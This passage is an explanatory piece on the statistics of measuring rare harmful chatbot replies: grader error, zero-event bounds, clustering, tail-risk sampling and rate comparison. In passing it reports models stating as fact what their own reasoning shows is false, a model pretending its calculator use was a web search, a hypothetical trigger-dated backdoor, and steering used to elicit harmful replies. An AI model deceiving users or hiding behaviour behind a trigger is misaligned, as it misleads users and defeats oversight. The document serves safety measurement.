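Instead of measuring the grader's specificity, people can read the flagged turns and count the real events, which takes much less work. They also have to read some unflagged turns, because otherwise the count would leave out events the grader missed. In this method, called two-stage sampling, the grader labels every turn, people review a random sample of flagged turns and another of unflagged turns, and the analyst weights each result by the number of turns it represents.

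Take 10 million turns with the same chatbot and grader. There are 1,000 severe events, of which the grader flags 900 and misses 100.

| | Turns | Reviewed | Severe events found | Turns each review represents | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,900 | 1,000 | 83 | 10.9 | 905 |
| Unflagged | 9,989,100 | 10,000 | 0 | 999 | 0 |

The flagged turns are easy to deal with. A thousand reviews put the number of real events among them between about 700 and 1,100.

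Severe events that the grader missed are much harder to estimate. If 3 in every 10,000 unflagged turns were severe events, a sample of 10,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. When reviewers find none in a sample that size, the usual 95% upper limit is therefore 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed events in nearly 10 million turns. The total could be anywhere from 900 to 3,900, and the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 23%. To bring the limit down to 100 missed events, people would have to read about 300,000 unflagged turns and find no severe events.

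The large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks one unflagged turn as severe, the estimate rises by about 1,000 and more than doubles. A second person should check every event found among the unflagged turns. Reviewers may also need more than the transcript. In the simulated market, auditors examined 24 judgments that an email contained a false claim, and in every case the claim could be identified as false only from the simulator's records.

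A small review can show that a grader misses a lot, but showing that misses are rare takes a far larger sample. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers read 29 turns that the automatic detectors had passed as free of mistreatment and found it in 4 of them. The 95% interval for the share of passed turns that contain mistreatment is wide, from 5.5% to 30.6%, but even the lower end would matter in a large log.

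A pilot review can help decide which records to review next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), reviewers checked 350 LinkedIn records that a model had labelled and found 62 misses and 8 false flags. Misses caused about 91% of the bias in the results, so the proposed procedure is to review unflagged records next. After the researchers added a rule based on location, misses caused about half the bias, so the procedure is to split the next batch between flagged and unflagged records.

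Developers can also choose which items to review by their estimated risk. Pinterest's existing safety models give each post a risk score, and the company is more likely to sample posts with high scores and many views. It then weights each sampled post to cancel out its higher or lower chance of selection. At the same labelling cost, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. In a simulation, the setting that relied most heavily on the scores gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as the recommended setting did, because a few low-scoring posts received very large weights. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for harms too rare to appear in an ordinary sample of conversations. This approach works best when the risk score picks up events that the grader misses. If neither detects a new kind of harm, reviewers will hardly ever see an example.

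### A two-stage audit of a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the grader's labels and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The grader had flagged all 6, plus 5 of the other 594.

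The measured sensitivity is 100%, but with only six cases the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. The specificity is 99.2%, and just over half of the flags were correct. That share was so high because about 1% of these conversations contained the risk. If the risk arose in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, the same specificity would produce about 840 false flags and at most 10 correct ones.

The researchers also estimated how often Ash failed to offer crisis resources to someone at risk. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the grader had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and found three such failures, all involving self-harm. Dividing 3 by the grader's sensitivity gives between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. The random sample contained no failures, but by itself that rules out only a rate above 0.5%, or more than 100 failures.

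The lower estimate assumes that the grader is as good at spotting conversations where Ash failed as those where it did well, which seems doubtful. In one of the three failures, the user had written only an ambiguous "SH", and both the chatbot and the grader could easily miss such vague language. The researchers made one useful check for failures that the grader might miss. The grader assessed each conversation four times, and for half of the sample, clinicians also reviewed the conversations that the grader had flagged only once or twice and the classifier had missed. They found no failures among those 318 conversations.

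### Newer ways to combine human and model labels

Several recent papers refine these corrections for model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and provides an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It also gives a rule for deciding how many correct and incorrect answers people should label.

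The main alternative is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses a random sample with both human and grader labels to measure how far the grader is off on average:

estimate = flag rate in the whole log − (flag rate in the sample − human-labelled rate in the sample)

PPI does not need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A refinement, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when it is unreliable. When Chen, Lu and colleagues used model judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless, at 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

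Those tests involved win rates near 50%, and the paper's simulations covered behaviour found in 10% to 90% of cases. Severe events are much rarer, so the next table applies the published formulas to the chatbot with 10 severe events per 100,000 turns, assuming that people review 11,000 turns. The standard error is roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the truth.

| Method | Standard error, per 100,000 turns |
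|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 34 |
| PPI, random sample | 30 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 9.5 |
| PPI++, random sample | 9.2 |
| Two-stage review (1,000 flagged, 10,000 unflagged) | 3.3 |

With a random sample, both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are about three times less precise than an estimate that ignores the grader. The sample contains only about 11 false flags, and the error from chance variation in that number is large relative to the true rate. PPI++ avoids this loss of precision by giving the grader almost no weight, so it gains very little from it. Two-stage review is much more precise because it uses the grader to decide which turns people should read.

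The human-labelled sample must also be representative of the log. Developers often add extra harmful examples to validation sets because there would otherwise be too few to measure sensitivity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this biases PPI, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as the grader's error rates are the same in the validation set and the log. A developer who knows how likely each item was to enter the sample can also correct the bias by weighting the items, as Pinterest does.

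### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI acknowledges the base-rate problem in a footnote to its estimates of mental-health risks among ChatGPT users. It describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (another name for sensitivity), and says it has to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

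OpenAI does not publish its grader's precision or recall, and the rates it reports are low enough for both to matter. It reports possible psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. If that is the share of messages the grader flagged, half of the flags would be false positives even at a specificity of 99.995%.

It does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how well the system detects people at risk. The rate does show how uncertain human labels can be. If clinicians erred independently and equally often, this level of agreement would mean each was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. These were difficult conversations, and clinicians would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones.

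Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders in OpenAI's deployment study have been "validated but may be imperfect". They used the same graders to forecast misbehaviour and to measure it after release, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the measured rates are right. They also warn that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. If a future model's reasoning became harder to read, the grader's sensitivity would fall, and the measured rate of deception could fall too.

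Anthropic discloses more about its disempowerment study, in which a small model screened conversations for a larger one. Sharma and colleagues report that the screener passed on almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. If it also missed about 12% of the severe reality-distortion cases, the corrected rate would be about 0.086%, slightly above the published 0.076%. However, the researchers judged the screener against the larger model's ratings, so the test can't reveal cases that both models missed. They also tested it on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It passed on about 22% of those but only 7% of the random sample in the main study, which suggests that the two sets differ considerably.

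False positives could have a bigger effect. The larger model rated 110,233 conversations. If it had wrongly rated 1% of them as severe for reality distortion, those errors would account for the entire published figure. The human check of this model covered 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales by one person. Even a perfect result on those 50 could not rule out a 1% error rate.

The model's ratings matched the human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one severity level 96% of the time. Anthropic summarises this as over 95% within one level, but this is weak assurance about the severe level, because a moderate case that the model wrongly rates severe still counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was also about five times as common as severe. Suppose that a log contains 4,000 moderate cases and 800 severe ones, and that the model puts a fifth of each group in the other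 category. It would then rate 1,440 cases as severe, 80% more than the true number, even though all of these ratings would be within one level.

| | Model says moderate | Model says severe |
|---|---|---|
| Really moderate | 3,200 | 800 |
| Really severe | 160 | 640 |
| **Total** | 3,360 | 1,440 |

The model rates 1,440 cases as severe when only 800 are, even though every rating is within one level of the correct one and 80% match exactly, which is better than Anthropic's result. More than half of the cases it rates as severe are actually moderate. A model that rates severity too low could undercount severe cases just as badly and still have every rating within one level.

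A more useful figure would be the share of conversations rated severe that people also judge severe. Two people could estimate it to within about 6 percentage points by reading 300 such conversations, but privacy makes this harder. Sharma and colleagues viewed no user data without permission, which probably explains why they validated their graders on conversations that users had chosen to rate. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users for permission to review their conversations, although people in the most sensitive situations may be the least likely to agree.

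## Estimating a rate from few events or none

Even a perfect grader may find only two severe events in a log, or none. A developer can still calculate a rate, but its relative precision depends mainly on the number of events. A log of 10,000 turns with 100 events gives a relatively more precise estimate of its rate than a log of a million turns with 4 events.

### What a clean log can rule out

Suppose a developer checks 100,000 turns without error and finds no severe events. The estimated rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, we can ask which rates would make a clean log surprising. As in the calculation of at-least-one shares, the chance that n independent turns contain none is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that any one turn is a severe event. By convention, analysts rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't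 rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a sample of n turns contains no severe events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 turns, the limit is about 3 per 100,000. A service that handles a billion turns a week could therefore produce nearly 30,000 severe events a week and still have a 5% chance of showing none in a sample of 100,000 turns.

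Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic in reverse. They had OpenAI's models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The 3 in the rule comes from the choice of 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

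### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

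Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death would only give an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. More common events can be tested with much less driving. For injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would bring the upper limit down to the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. But Google's cars had already been in two crashes that injured someone, so they could no longer pass a test that allowed no injuries.

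If one death occurred, the demonstration would take about 435 million miles, because the upper limit would be 4.74 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes upper limits for zero to ten fatal crashes. It criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. They used the normal distribution for larger calculations, such as the 5 billion miles they say would show a 20% improvement over human drivers. About 43 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to be reasonable, and they suggest an exact method for counts below 30.

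### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

Ruling out a failure that nobody has thought of yet takes more data. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in production, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate. An automated audit would search about 700,000 conversations for behaviour outside the categories they already tracked.

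They assumed that the audit would notice any new type of failure that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new types and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any whose rate was above the threshold. Splitting the 5% equally among the 10 types allows each at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. If the expected count is 10, the actual count would fall below 10 about 46% of the time, so an expected count of 10 is not enough. If the expected count is 20, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the chance of 9 or fewer events is 0.5%. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000 turns. The next table shows how much each requirement adds.

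| Occurrences needed | New types allowed for | Expected events | Threshold per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The first row is the rule of three. Most of the increase comes from requiring 10 occurrences rather than from allowing for 10 types.

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. If its assumptions hold, no new type occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 turns. One assumption, that the audit detects everything that occurs 10 times, is doubtful. If detection took 20 occurrences, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 21,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one retrospective success, in which it detected "calculator hacking", where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited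 because the behaviour was relatively common.

The threshold also doesn't account for severity. A developer might accept a new verbal tic in 1 in 35,000 turns but not a new way of helping someone make a weapon. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives absurd results when there are few events. The table compares this method with three better ones for a log of 100,000 turns. All intervals are in events per 100,000 turns.

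| Events found | ±1.96 standard errors | Exact Poisson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |

With zero events, the usual method implies that the developer is certain the rate is zero. With one event, it includes negative rates.

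The exact 95% Poisson interval contains every rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. Its upper limit for zero events is 3.7, compared with 3 under the rule of three, because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is slightly too wide on average.

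The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate rather than the observed count, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the count is zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses it when sampling a model's outputs directly. The Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, starts from a weak assumption about the rate, roughly equivalent to having already seen half an event, and is usually narrower. The exact interval is the best of the three for supporting a claim that a model is safe, because it is the only one guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. With ten or more events, the choice of interval makes little difference.

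Williams and colleagues use the Jeffreys assumption to replace zero rates, because they compare rates by dividing one by another. Their smoothed rate is

(events + ½) ÷ (turns + 1)

Adding 0.5 to each event count gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000 turns for zero events in 200,000 turns, and 0.07 for zero events in 700,000. Their ratio suggests a 3.5-fold difference between two models, even though neither has produced an event. The smoothed rates are useful for keeping calculations finite, but readers also need the original counts.

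In the study, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns. That is roughly 26 events in about 700,000 turns, and the exact interval runs from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The upper end is more than twice the lower, even though this is one of the largest published samples of chatbot traffic.

### How much data a useful estimate needs

The number of events needed depends on the precision wanted. The standard error of a count x is about √x, or about 1 ÷ √x as a proportion of the count. For a margin of 20% either way at 95% confidence, 1.96 ÷ √x must equal 0.2, so x is about 96. Dividing the number of events by the expected rate gives the exposure needed.

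| Margin | Events needed | Turns at 3.7 per 100,000 | Miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 0.4 million | 1.4 billion |
| ±20% | 96 | 2.6 million | 8.8 billion |
| ±10% | 384 | 10.4 million | 35 billion |
| ±5% | 1,537 | 41.5 million | 141 billion |

The first row is approximate because 15 events are too few for this formula to be accurate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles in the second row. A large chatbot company could collect 2.6 million turns within hours, so its main constraints are the cost of grading and users' privacy. Estimating the rate of a common behaviour takes far less data. In 322 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 presented as fact something that its own reasoning indicated was untrue, and 30,000 turns would be enough to estimate that rate to within 20%.

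Detecting a change between two models takes even more data than estimating one rate roughly. If the rates are r₁ and r₂, the number of turns needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, to 80%. Detecting a rise from 3.7 to 5.55 per 100,000, a 1.5-fold change, requires about 2.1 million turns per model. Detecting a fall by the same factor, from 3.7 to about 2.5, requires 3.2 million because there are fewer events to count.

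Kalra and Paddock give 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement in fatality rates, but that distance provides only 50% power, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the human fatality rate is known exactly. Like the formula for turns, they also assume that one event does not make another more likely.

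### When events come in groups

Road deaths are not independent, because one crash can kill several people. Driverless Future, a blog about self-driving cars, therefore argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, or 1.09 deaths per fatal crash. Since fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, RAND's 275 million miles would become about 300 million.

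Harmful replies can cluster much more strongly, since a chatbot that endorses a delusion in one turn is likely to do so again in the next. Analysts often allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent turns that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of turns, m is the number in each conversation, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. For rare events, ρ is approximately the chance that another turn from the same conversation is harmful, given that one turn is.

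Suppose a log has 100,000 turns from 5,000 conversations of 20 turns each, and the correlation between turns in the same conversation is 0.3. Dividing the number of turns by 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, gives an effective sample size of about 15,000. If there are no events, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 20 per 100,000 turns, instead of the 3 it would give if turns were independent. But the correlation between events can't be estimated from a log without events, so the developer would have to take it from another log. Applying the rule to conversations is safer. If none of the 5,000 conversations has a harmful turn, the upper limit is 6 per 10,000 conversations, however the turns within them are correlated.

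If grading is the main cost, grading one turn from each of 100,000 conversations is better than grading every turn from 5,000. Williams and colleagues graded only the final reply in each conversation, although one user could still have contributed several conversations.

Clustering also makes counts vary more from week to week than the Poisson distribution allows. The negative binomial distribution, which Reagan and colleagues used for phone handling, has an extra parameter k for this:

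variance = mean + mean² ÷ k

If a chatbot produces an average of 10 severe events a week and k is 5, the variance is 30 instead of the Poisson value of 10. An interval around the weekly rate should then be about 1.7 times as wide. As k increases, the variance approaches the Poisson value.

ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates seem to vary in this way. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and other adjustments during the deployment may explain some of that variation. Whatever the cause, an interval based only on one week's count is a poor guide to the following week's rate.

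If the log has account identifiers, a developer can use the bootstrap, which relies on the observed differences between users instead of an assumed distribution. A program draws users at random from the log, with replacement, until it has as many as the original. Some users appear several times and others not at all, and all of a user's turns are included each time that user is drawn. The program calculates the rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

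Suppose a large log contains 12 harmful replies. If 12 users received one each, a bootstrap that resamples users gives an interval of about 6 to 19 replies. If three users received four each, the interval is 0 to about 28. Resampling individual turns would give about 6 to 19 in both cases. However, the bootstrap is unreliable when very few users are affected, and useless when none are, because every resample then contains zero events.

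### Ranking topics with different amounts of data

Rankings are especially unreliable when counts are small. Suppose a developer ranks subjects by their rate of harmful replies. One subject has 1 harmful reply in 2,000 turns, or 50 per 100,000. Another has 60 in 200,000 turns, or 30 per 100,000. The first subject ranks higher because of a single reply. If that reply had been harmless, the subject's rate would be zero and it would rank last.

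Traffic engineers have long had this problem with roads. A short road with two crashes in a year can top a list of dangerous roads, only to have none the following year without any repair. Setting a minimum amount of data, as Feng and colleagues did when they ranked streets in Charlottesville, removes the worst cases but also discards information. Many engineers instead use a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each road's estimate towards the average for similar roads. The pull is strongest where there is little data, and the result is called a shrunken estimate:

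estimate = w × average rate for the group + (1 − w) × observed rate

w = 1 ÷ (1 + expected events ÷ k)

The expected events are the number the road would have at the group's average rate. The parameter k, from the negative binomial distribution, measures how much the true rates differ within the group. A small k means the rates differ greatly, so each road's own record should count for more. The method is "empirical" because the analyst estimates the average and k from the data on all the roads.

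Suppose the chatbot averages 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns across all subjects, and k is 1. At that rate, we would expect 0.2 harmful replies in the small subject and 20 in the large one.

| Subject | Events | Turns | Observed rate per 100,000 | Weight on the average | Shrunken rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2,000 | 50 | 83% | 17 |
| Large | 60 | 200,000 | 30 | 5% | 29 |
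| Small, no events | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 83% | 8 |

The large subject now ranks above the small one, and the subject with no events no longer looks perfectly safe.

The order depends on k, though. If k were 0.1, meaning that some subjects are far more dangerous than others, the small subject's estimate would be 37 and it would rank first again. With only a few subjects, nobody can estimate k well. Even when k is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 46 per 100,000 for the small subject and from 22 to 37 for the large one. The developer should work on the large subject first but also grade more turns from the small one.

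Shrinkage can also hide a danger if the comparison group is wrong. If the subject with little data is nerve agents and most of the others are cooking and homework, the average across all subjects is a poor guide to how often the model will fail on nerve agents. Engineers usually compare a road with others of the same type and similar traffic, and a developer could similarly group subjects by how dangerous a bad answer would be.

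### Measuring failures too rare for the log

Some failures are too rare to appear in any random sample that a developer can afford to grade. One option is stratified sampling, which works like Pinterest's risk-based sampling except that the developer divides the log into groups and grades more turns from the riskier ones. Suppose 90% of severe events fall in the 1% of turns that mention weapons, drugs or self-harm. Grading 100,000 of those turns would find 90 times as many events as grading 100,000 random ones. But stratified sampling finds only failures that have already happened, so researchers need to run the model again to measure anything rarer.

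*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single run can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from a standard test set and used no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training). Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they gave only their most probable reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

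Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by "steering" it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely. They sampled replies from the unsafe version, then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

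As a simplified example, suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply half the time, and each of those replies is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. In 500 samples there will be about 250 harmful replies, each with a weight of 1 ÷ 5,000. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, so the original model would give a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts. If we sampled the original model 500 times instead, we would find no harmful replies 95% of the time.

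In the tests, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the researchers left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples included no harmful reply, so the tests provide little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. They still report some estimates well below that, including one of 5 in a trillion. Even a direct estimate of 1 in 1,000 is based on only 10 harmful replies, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

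The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models, and it relies on a grader that can make mistakes. More importantly, it estimates the probability of harm for a particular request, while a harm rate also depends on how often users send each request. Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful reply to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", but 19% for one rewording. A developer would need to know how real users phrase such questions before converting these probabilities into a rate per 100,000 turns.

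Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also use an unsafe version of a model, but blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling to do equally well at separating requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from requests that it never complied with. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale in their experiments, but they warn that it may not be in others.

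### Forecasting from the worst requests

A small test can also be used to forecast failures over a much larger number of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the risk comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to make a model fail. They estimate the probability of failure for every request in the test, then use the ten highest to extrapolate how the highest probability will grow as the number of requests increases.

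The extrapolation relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. If that result holds, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests fails 1 time in 10^4, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails 1 time in 10^3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.25 and then about 1.69, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should fail about 1 time in 49, although the researchers tested only 1,000.

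Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, which makes large ratios more likely. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. That advantage matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

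Most of these tests measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts also extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while a large chatbot handles billions of requests. Because each forecast uses only ten requests, a different test set can change it considerably. The researchers assume that future requests will resemble the test set, but attackers adapt to a new model. The same assumption limits estimates based on old traffic. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount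 of ordinary traffic from 2026 would reveal the problem, and Hilton thinks methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Researchers also need a way to decide which of these methods is best, and common measures of error work badly for tiny probabilities. Suppose the true probability of a failure is 1 in a million, and one method estimates zero while another estimates 1 in 100,000. If we square the errors, the second estimate looks 81 times worse, although most safety teams would prefer the overestimate. If we compare logarithms instead, the estimate of zero has an infinite error, so a single zero makes a method's average score meaningless.

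Estimates of zero are common in this field. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often small models produce a particular rare word or word fragment. They found importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than direct sampling. To score estimates of zero, they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice.

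Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for probability estimates that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used it to test estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When both kinds of error counted about equally, their method did best on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

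A developer should therefore decide how serious each kind of error would be before choosing a method. Overestimates may be acceptable when the developer is deciding whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. They are less acceptable when engineers are using the estimates to decide which of 50 minor faults to fix first, since a method that exaggerates some faults more than others would lead them to choose the wrong ones.

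## Comparing rates between models, periods and systems

A developer comparing the rates of severe events for two models can draw the wrong conclusion if people used the models for different things, even after counting the events correctly, choosing a sensible unit of exposure, and correcting for the grader's mistakes.

### When every part improves and the total gets worse

Suppose an old chatbot gives 80 harmful replies per 100,000 turns on personal topics and 2 per 100,000 on technical ones. Its successor gives 60 and 1.5, so both rates are 25% lower. But people confide in the new model more, and personal topics rise from 10% to 20% of turns. As a result, the overall rate rises from 9.8 to 13.2 harmful replies per 100,000 turns.

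| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 100,000 personal turns | 80 | 60 |
| Harmful replies per 100,000 technical turns | 2 | 1.5 |
| Personal topics as a share of use | 10% | 20% |
| **Overall rate per 100,000 turns** | 9.8 | 13.2 |

The overall rate rises by 35% even though both of its component rates fall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because the overall rate is an average weighted by use, and use has shifted towards the more dangerous topics.

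Users now receive more harmful replies than before, at 13.2 per 100,000 turns, and anyone planning support for them should know that. But bringing back the old model in response would raise the rate to 17.6 with the new mix of topics.

The usual remedy is direct standardisation, which applies both models' rates to one fixed mix:

standardised rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the standard mix × rate in that group)

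With the old mix as the standard, the new model's rate is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 7.35 per 100,000, which is 25% below the old model's 9.8. With the new mix as the standard, the new model's rate is 13.2, again 25% below the old model's 17.6.

The two standards agree because the technical and personal rates fell by the same proportion. If the new model's technical rate had risen from 2 to 3 instead, its overall rate would still be lower on the old mix, at 8.7 against 9.8. But it would be higher on a coding platform where personal topics make up 2% of use, at 4.1 against 3.6. The overall rates would be equal at a personal share of about 5%. A developer should therefore choose the standard mix before seeing the results, and publish the rate for each group so that readers can apply their own mix.

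Direct standardisation requires a reasonably precise rate in every group, which is hard to get for rare events. Dividing a log by 20 topics, 10 languages and 5 lengths of conversation creates 1,000 groups. At 13.2 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, a million turns contain only 132, so at least 868 groups would have none. Indirect standardisation requires reliable group rates only for the old model. The analyst applies those rates to the new model's mix to get an expected count, then divides the new model's actual count by it. Here that is 13.2 ÷ 17.6, or 0.75. Because the ratio is weighted by the new model's own mix, it isn't strictly comparable with a third model's ratio.

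Both methods adjust only for differences the analyst has measured. If conversations in the "personal topics" category used to be mostly about homesickness and are now mostly about self-harm, the rate within that category could rise with no change in the model. And if the new model's warmth drew people into personal conversations, standardising removes part of its real effect.

### Tesla's miles between crashes

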